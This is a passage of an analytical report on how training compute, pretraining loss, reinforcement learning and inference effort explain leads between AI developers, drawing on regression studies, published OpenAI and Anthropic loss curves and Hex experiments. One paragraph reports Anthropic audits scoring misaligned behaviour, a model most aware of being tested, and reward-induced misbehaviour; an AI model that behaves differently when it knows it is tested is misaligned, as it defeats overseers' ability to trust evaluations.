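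### How much frontier performance comes from compute

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their two examples are the best models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B (77%) and GPT-4.5 (88%). Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects explain 14%, and 47% remains unexplained. The 32% is a share of the differences in score between models, while the 88% is a share of GPT-4.5's own score.

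The 88% figure depends on the starting point. The equation reproduces both published shares if compute's contribution is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 300,000 times less than GPT-3 used. Counting from 10²¹ FLOP instead gives 62% for Llama 2 and 84% for GPT-4.5. Neither set of shares measures how much of the gap between two leading labs comes from compute, because both labs are very far from either starting point.

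The improvement from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, is more informative. The difference is 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute contributed 2.9, more than the entire improvement, while shared progress added 0.7, the developer effect added 0.3 and the model effect subtracted 1.3.

That result depends on a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is almost certainly too high. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times Llama 2's compute. A run that size would take more than three years on 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 62 times less. With that figure and the same slope, compute explains 1.5 of the 2.5, or about 60%, and the negative model effect disappears.

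Epoch AI's figure has its own weakness, because it appears to come from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. A model whose compute is inferred from its scores will look about as efficient as expected. Elsewhere, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3, which used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used that much, compute would explain 86% of the improvement.

Llama 2 70B is also a poor starting point for the frontier. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Llama 2, and Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute grew 3-fold to 22-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, depending on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right.

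Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose size they had taken from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period. It improved on Llama 2's score by 1.8 in log-odds, and they attributed 1.5 of this to compute, so compute again seems to explain most of the improvement. But this calculation uses the overstated compute for DeepSeek-V3. With 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times Llama 2's compute, the contribution of compute falls to about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the improvement.

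The estimate that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance is therefore unreliable. Compute may well have been the largest single cause of GPT-4.5's improvement, but it clearly wasn't the largest cause of DeepSeek-V3's.

### What the slope means for a lead

Suppose two labs release models at the same time. The shared period effect cancels, and the gap between the models is

gap in log-odds = β × log₁₀(R) + difference in developer effects + difference in model effects

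where R is the ratio of their training compute. The first term is the best-supported part of the study. The slope hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues let it differ between periods, and curves with a somewhat different shape gave similar results. There was a hint that it became steeper, from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The other two terms can easily outweigh the first. The 41x spread between models equals 1.27 in log-odds, while a tenfold compute advantage is worth 0.79. If model effects follow a bell curve and the labs are otherwise equally good, a lab with ten times the compute has the better model about 87% of the time, and a lab with three times the compute about 70% of the time. The true chances are probably somewhat higher, because errors in the compute figures exaggerate the spread between models.

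Converting the gap into time doesn't require the slope β. A flatter slope makes the compute advantage worth fewer points, but the frontier also gains fewer points each year, so β cancels out and the lead in years is again ln(R) / ln(g × a).

The study contributes an estimate of a, the annual rate of shared progress, to this formula. If raw compute grows 5x a year and a is 3.5, a tenfold compute ratio corresponds to a lead of just under 10 months. If all the shared progress were familiarity with multiple-choice tests, a would be 1 and the lead would be 17 months. The work of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore makes a longer lead more plausible, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024.

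Reasoning models are harder to fit into this framework. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. With the ten included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Most frontier models are now reasoning models, and on the Epoch AI index they have improved more than twice as fast as other models.

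The formula 6 × parameters × tokens also leaves out most reinforcement learning. This hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took only about 5,000 of its 2.8 million chip-hours. It matters much more for GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute in total. In the regression, that improvement would show up as better methods. But OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the experiments behind GPT-5 probably used more compute than those behind GPT-4.5. An advantage that looks like skill in a regression on final training runs can therefore come from a lab's total compute.

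MMLU-Pro no longer leaves much room to measure a lead. At the slope for all models, a model with ten times GPT-4.5's compute should score 92%, and one with a hundred times its compute 96%. A few badly written questions or wrong answer keys could hide the difference.

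## From compute to loss: the OpenAI and Anthropic curves

Mertens and colleagues used a regression to predict test scores directly from training compute, skipping the intermediate step of loss. Loss can keep falling when a test like MMLU-Pro has little room left for higher scores, and familiarity with multiple-choice questions does little to lower it. But frontier developers hardly ever published their models' loss until OpenAI did so in November 2026 and Anthropic in December. Before then, anyone converting compute into loss had to rely on older research.

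### The power law

The best-known work of this kind is Chinchilla, a 2022 study in which DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the right balance between model size and training data. For models with that balance, the results roughly follow

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where L is the loss per token and C is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the rest is the reducible loss.

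Multiplying compute by R multiplies the reducible loss by R^(−0.155). Ten times the compute cuts it by 30%, and three times the compute cuts it by 16%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times the compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gap to a model with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
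| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

On the imaginary scale used earlier, ten times the compute always added 10 points, but here it always removes the same share of the remaining loss. Two developers with a constant compute ratio therefore slowly converge in loss as both grow, although the time lag between them doesn't shrink. If effective compute grows 15x a year on both sides, the loss gap from a tenfold ratio narrows by about a third each year, but the follower stays ten months behind.

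A loss gap of 0.061 per token means that the better model gives each correct token about 6% more probability on average. These advantages multiply across tokens, so the better model gives a 100-token passage about 450 times the probability that the weaker model does.

The constants reflect DeepMind's training methods and text in 2022. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that gave the study its name, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so every row of the table is an extrapolation. For a developer with better methods, C stands for effective compute.

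### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark score usually follows an S-curve as loss falls, so the same gap in loss can mean very different gaps in score. Take three imaginary benchmarks on which

score = σ(50 × (H − L))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Epoch Capabilities Index, H is the loss at which a model scores 50%, and the factor of 50 sets how steep the curve is. H is 1.92 for the easy benchmark, 1.82 for the medium one and 1.72 for the hard one.

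| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.904 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.843 | 98% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.800 | 99.8% | 73% | 1.8% |

Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.043. That adds about 2 points on the easy benchmark, 49 on the medium one and less than 2 on the hard one. Someone who tested the two models only on the easy and hard benchmarks would conclude that a tenfold compute advantage buys almost nothing. (The curve for MMLU-Pro is much gentler. The slope that Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to a factor of roughly 13 to 18 instead of 50.)

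According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression, which they used to explain why small improvements in loss can change a model's behaviour so much. In their view, a model can predict unfamiliar text well only if it has learned the structure behind the text, and that structure is useful for other things too. This theory gives a reason to expect large effects, but it doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

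If log-odds rise in proportion to the fall in loss, as on these imaginary benchmarks, each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 30% less than the one before. Mertens and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, but they found a flatter slope among large models, as one would expect if loss were a better predictor than the logarithm of compute.

### OpenAI's curve

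*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, the models as they are after pretraining. Log-perplexity is another name for loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured all of its models on the same text from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. An unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. These losses are far below Chinchilla's floor of 1.7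 because code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so Chinchilla's 2022 constants don't apply to them.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham to fit two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, excluding the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, though the true factor could be from about 4 to 10.

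This changes what a loss gap is worth in time. A gap of 0.022 was a year of progress at the old rate. At the new rate it is

0.022 / 0.156 = 0.14 years, or about seven weeks

The unreleased model is 0.029 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model. That is a lead of 16 months at the old rate and just over two months at the new one.

Look-back leads are even less certain where the curve is flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. If a rival's base model now had the same loss as those two, the rival could be described as 44 months behind, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, or 11 months behind, counting from GPT-5.2's release in December 2025.

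### Why the fall sped up

If effective compute grew at a constant rate, loss would fall by a little less each year, because less reducible loss would remain. OpenAI's curve doesn't have this shape, so either the training or the measurement must have changed.

OpenAI treats the acceleration as real and says an avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI's growing role in research could be one cause. If the new pace lasts, old loss gaps will close in weeks, but only for developers that can keep up.

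A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI spent about two years pretraining badly and then caught up. The power law allows a rough check. For small changes,

annual fall in loss ≈ 0.155 × (L − floor) × ln(annual growth of effective compute)

OpenAI hasn't published the floor for its code, but it must be below 0.68 if OpenAI expects its models to reach that loss. With a loss of 0.9 and a floor of 0.5, the old rate of 0.022 a year implies that effective compute for pretraining grew only 1.4x a year. Even a floor of 0.68 gives only 1.9x, well below the estimates of 12x to 15x or more for the field as a whole. At the new rate, a loss of 0.8 and a floor of 0.5 give growth of 29x a year, but the result ranges from 7x to 150x for floors between 0.3 and 0.6.

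So the slow years seem harder to explain than the fast one. The calculation assumes that Chinchilla's exponent also holds for OpenAI's code, but the old rate is so low that a moderately different exponent wouldn't explain it. The slow years fit rumours from late 2025 of a failed pretraining attempt at OpenAI. They would also fit a choice of priorities, since OpenAI put much of its effort into reasoning models in those years and built several of them on base models about as good as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, so OpenAI could achieve lower losses when it was willing to pay for them.

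If OpenAI was catching up, neither rate describes normal progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.149 in three years and eight months, or 0.041 a year. At that rate, a gap of 0.022 equals six and a half months of progress. This average is probably the safest rate for a gap that built up over several years, while the new rate is better for forecasting the next few months.

The measurement also has weaknesses. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text, though thezvi doubts that this explains the pattern. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

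Another possible source of error is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one, and a model's losses on it add up to 905. The loss per token is then 0.905 with the old tokenizer and 0.953 with the new one, although the model predicts the passage equally well. That difference equals more than two years of progress at OpenAI's old rate. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart may hide real gains between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer change wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI made another one then.

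### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it works badly as a limit on AI development, which is how Pachocki wants to use it.

The table below gives figures from Kaplan's post as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

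| Model | Loss on the developer's own data | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
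| Anthropic internal, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster recently, but its pace has increased by much less than a factor of seven. The loss went from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of 0.018 a year. By November 2026 the best internal model was at 0.225. Even if all of the improvement since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come in 2026, the pace that year would be less than four times the earlier one. This makes it more likely that part of OpenAI's acceleration was a recovery specific to OpenAI, and that only the rest reflects faster progress across the field.

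Public releases can also trail far behind internal models. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2, which has a loss of 0.237. The internal model from November scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the capability scale, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year. A Chinese developer that caught up with Fable 5.2 would still be well behind what Anthropic uses internally.

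### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about a month of progress at OpenAI's old rate, while the capability score rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

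The Claude 3 Sonnet models follow the same pattern, with three versions all at 0.279 while scores rose by more than 10 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do but no maximum.

The ratio between changes in loss and changes in capability isn't stable either. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both non-reasoning models, each 0.01 drop in loss came with a gain of 3.6 capability points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the gain was only 1.9 points, even though reinforcement learning presumably improved as well. According to 机器之心, METR also found that OpenAI's gains on the Epoch index hadn't sped up nearly as much as its reductions in loss. The claim that a year's gap in loss now closes in seven weeks therefore applies to pretraining, not to capability as a whole.

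Developers could also easily distort loss once a limit depends on it. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test data. Each would raise the measured loss without much harm to the finished product. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a bad figure would barely hurt sales. A poor score on a capability index is harder to fake, because the developer has to sell a worse model or lie about it. These concerns apply to future limits. OpenAI and Anthropic published their present curves before any such limit existed, when they had little reason to look weak.

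Pachocki's case for using loss is still serious. Loss covers a very wide range of abilities in a single number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Under the proposal, each lab would promise not to go below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached an agreed milestone.

Kaplan fears that such a promise would push labs towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models from the same generation, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being tested. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add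 capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How little the curves reveal about compute

Neither company plotted loss against compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes OpenAI's openness but would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, the curves don't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

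Anthropic gave one figure. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that moved the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress so fast that loss is now more informative about a model than the size of its training run. A developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

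This weakens any conversion that starts from the compute ratio between two training runs. It weakens conversions that start from total compute much less, because Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Labs still need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

### Comparing losses measured on different data

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but nobody can tell from these numbers which is the better base model, because each company used its own data and units. Kaplan accepts that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights.

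Even comparing the shapes of the two curves requires care. The ratio between a curve's later and earlier slopes doesn't depend on units, so Anthropic's factor of less than four can be compared with OpenAI's factor of seven. But a curve flattens as it nears its floor, and the floors of the two datasets are unknown and probably different.

Not knowing the loss floor also makes it hard to convert a loss gap into a compute ratio, even within one company. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. With Chinchilla's exponent, that gap corresponds to 1.5 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3 and 3.6 times if the floor is 0.6.

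Researchers can easily correct for different tokenizers by dividing a model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. The choice of text matters more and is harder to correct for. OpenAI's models have probably seen a lot of code in OpenAI's house style, so Claude might do badly on a test of such code without being worse at predicting code in general.

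If both companies ran the same few open-weight models on their private data, the results would provide reference points for comparing the two scales. Better still, an outside evaluator could run all the base models on one set of new texts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host embedded evaluators, who could do this.

Such comparisons already exist for open-weight models. Magic measured the loss of its own models and public base models on the same private code, in bits per byte. Its larger model cost about $4 million to train. According to Magic's scaling curves, reaching the same loss with the methods behind DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost more than $100 million. Here the loss gap does translate into a compute ratio, of at least 25. The ratio might be smaller on ordinary prose, because Magic specialises in coding.

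In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 on web text, code and other material newer than anything the models had trained on. The kind of text made little difference to the result, which weakens Ord's objection that OpenAI tested only on code. Ivanov then predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores.

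At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) therefore came from something other than better pretraining. If the same is true of closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially if the cap forced labs to put all their effort into the stages after pretraining.

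The same split applies to a lead. A developer that matched its rival's base model today but was a year behind in everything after pretraining would still trail by about 7 points, or six months.

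## Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer with less training compute can try to make up for it by letting its model use more compute on each answer. Whether this works depends on how much extra inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. The clearest measurement of this exchange rate comes from a board game.

### The Hex experiment

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex using AlphaZero. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In AlphaZero, the network suggests promising moves, and a tree search explores where they lead. The search picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by learning from games played with the search.

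Hex has simple rules, and its difficulty depends on board size. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and networks from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. During training, Jones saved 2,800 network snapshots, then had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair.

The games gave each snapshot an Elo rating, the scale used in chess. If one player is rated d points above another, then

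chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Jones set perfect play at zero, so all weaker players have negative ratings.

For each amount of training compute, Jones recorded the best rating any network reached. Between random play and perfect play, this rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A player with twice its opponent's training compute is therefore 150 points ahead and wins about 70% of games. With three times the compute it wins 80%, and with ten times it wins 95%.

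Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time, which is close to the result in Hex. Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

A tenfold compute advantage is worth 500 points only in the middle of the curve. Very small training runs produce players no better than random, and nobody can improve on perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the same advantage can be worth 500 points on a large board and nothing on a small one that both players have mastered.

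All these players searched 64 positions per move, both in training and in the rating games. Jones then took networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 position to 512. More search made them much stronger, along an S-shaped curve. With ten times the training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. A player with 1/R of its opponent's training compute therefore needs

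search multiplier = R^1.18

because 10^1.18 is about 15. For a ratio of 3 the multiplier is 3.6, and for a ratio of 100 it is 225.

Jones had expected search to be a poor substitute for training because a search uses so little compute in comparison. The likely explanation is that training has to prepare the network for every position it might encounter, while a search only has to find a good move in one position.

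The trade has a lower limit because a player can't search less than one position. A player that searches 64 positions can cut its search 15-fold once, to about four, but not twice. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson repeated the experiment for Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* and found that the exchange rate changed with playing strength. Weak players needed a little over 40 times the search to replace a tenfold increase in training compute. At perfect play, no trade was possible. Near perfect play, 13 times the search replaced 40 times the training compute, because larger networks alone stopped improving at about −500 Elo.

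Strength also rises with the logarithm of training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). This supports the 500-point slope more than the factor of 15, which comes from one game on one board size.

### Exchange rates before reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at language models, when GPT-4 was the best available and answered without long reasoning. They expected that for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times the inference compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Tasks that depend on specific facts were an exception, presumably because a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

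The amount of training compute that inference compute could replace depended heavily on how easily someone could check the answers. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming problems, wrote many candidate programs and submitted a few. When it could submit only ten, about 28 times the inference compute made up for training with a tenth of the compute, and further samples eventually stopped helping. If an automatic test could check every candidate, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times the inference compute might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. They had little confidence in this figure. It extrapolates far beyond the data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems the gains from extra samples ran out.

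Later results from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, showed how much a model can gain from having many attempts checked. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that a version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points at the International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. Few real tasks have a grader that accepts 10,000 attempts, although formal mathematics and some kinds of hacking come close.

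Developers can also make the opposite trade by training a smaller model on more text than would be best for training alone, so that each later answer takes less compute. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, 16 times the training compute could cut inference compute about fivefold at the same loss. A leader with plenty of training compute can therefore use some of it to reduce the compute needed to serve customers, while the follower needs more compute per answer for the same quality.

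### What reasoning models changed

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. These models' accuracy on many tests rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they write. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring method raised it to 93%.

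In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord tries to separate the benefit of better reasoning from the benefit of longer reasoning. He compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base. For each test, he estimates what the new model would score if it used only as many tokens as the old one. He attributes the gain up to that score to training and the rest to longer reasoning.

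| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much. The split comes from a single pair of models. It is also a little misleading about causes, because the model could use the extra tokens well only after reinforcement learning. But it shows that a reasoning model on a tight budget loses most of its advantage.

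A more recent estimate of the exchange rate comes from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which groups public test results by training compute and by tokens used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models in one group needed about 111,300 tokens for the whole test. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, close to Jones's 15 in Hex. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts imply 1.16.)

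The agreement with Hex may be a coincidence. The estimate comes from one score on one test, the training compute of most closed models is also estimated, and models with more training compute may also have had better methods. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute per token is roughly the square root of the training compute. By that rule, the larger model uses 3.2 times as much compute per token, so 14 times as many tokens from the smaller model take only about 4.6 times the compute.

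Some gaps can't be closed with any amount of inference compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, groups of models with more training compute had higher top scores at every token budget, and each group's scores eventually levelled off. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, which makes them a cleaner comparison. The larger model had nine times the training compute and scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much from each additional token, so the gap widened as both models reasoned for longer. On tau2-bench, where models act as customer service agents, the smaller model gained more.

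### Reinforcement learning as a third place to spend

Reinforcement learning, like pretraining, uses compute before release, but it has its own rate of return. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of AIME accuracy, one against reinforcement learning compute and one against thinking time, both on logarithmic axes. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* reads from these charts that a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

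Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore improves performance about as much as three times the inference compute. Later models roughly fit this ratio. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

Ord then links both to pretraining by assuming that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth 100 times the pretraining compute, citing Jones and Epoch AI. At Jones's rate, matching 100 times the pretraining compute would take only 225 times the inference compute, and Ord's figure is closer to Epoch AI's. The table uses Ord's rates.

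| More pretraining compute | Equivalent inference compute per answer | Equivalent reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5x | 27x |
| 10x | 32x | 1,000x |
| 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

The figures in the last column were less prohibitive at first than they look, because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pretraining.

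A follower with a tenfold disadvantage in pretraining compute can still match the leader's reinforcement learning if that stage is small. Suppose the leader pretrains with 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower with 10²⁵. If the leader adds 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the follower can match it with a tenth of the compute it used for pretraining, but matching 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times its pretraining compute. Early reasoning models were probably easier to copy because their reinforcement learning used little compute relative to pretraining. DeepSeek-R1, which came close to o1 within months, is consistent with that.

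Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, the charts contain few points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one small-scale study, a newer method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. If that held at the frontier, increasing compute for reinforcement learning would improve performance about as much as increasing it for inference. The direction of Ord's comparison seems more reliable than its size.

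### One model at several effort levels

Developers now let customers choose how much effort a model puts into a task, so outsiders can measure the effect of inference compute with training held fixed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for OpenAI's model at all five effort settings. The token counts are totals for Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

| Effort | Output tokens | Index score | Minutes per task |
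|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 54.3 million | 57 | 19.2 |

Moving from low to medium effort used 1.8 times as many tokens and raised the score by 9 points. Moving from medium to max used three times as many tokens but raised the score by only 5 points, when it would have risen by 17 if it had kept increasing with the logarithm of tokens at its initial rate. Logarithmic returns to inference compute therefore hold over a limited range, as they did for search in Hex.

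Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a wider range. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model's five effort settings used between 13.1 and 143.7 million tokens and scored from 58 to 66 on an earlier version of the index. That 8-point range is twice the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, with both at max effort. Going from extra high to max added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

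Higher effort settings do not always improve a model's results. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* tested models on more than 150 web research tasks. Three of the four best models scored the same or worse at higher effort, and cost much more to run.

These ranges limit how much training compute a follower can replace by raising its effort setting. Fable 5.1's range is a factor of 11 in tokens, which is equivalent to about 5 times the training compute at Ord's rate and about 8 times at Jones's. With effective compute growing 15x a year, a factor of 5 to 8 equals seven to nine months of progress. The choice of effort setting can therefore change a measured lag by about as much as the average lag of Chinese models on the Epoch index. Astra's narrower range is equivalent to 3 to 4 times the training compute, or five to six months.

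The gap between Z.AI's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5 depends on Opus 5's effort setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Elo ratings for what appears to be AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. GLM-5.2 at max effort was rated 1254, slightly above Opus 5 at low effort (1223). Opus 5 was rated 1470 at medium effort and, by September, 1685 at max effort, over 400 points above GLM-5.2.

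### A follower with a tenth of the training compute

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a follower spends $10 million. Both pay the same price per unit of compute and use equally good methods. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The follower tries to match the leader's answers by using more inference compute.

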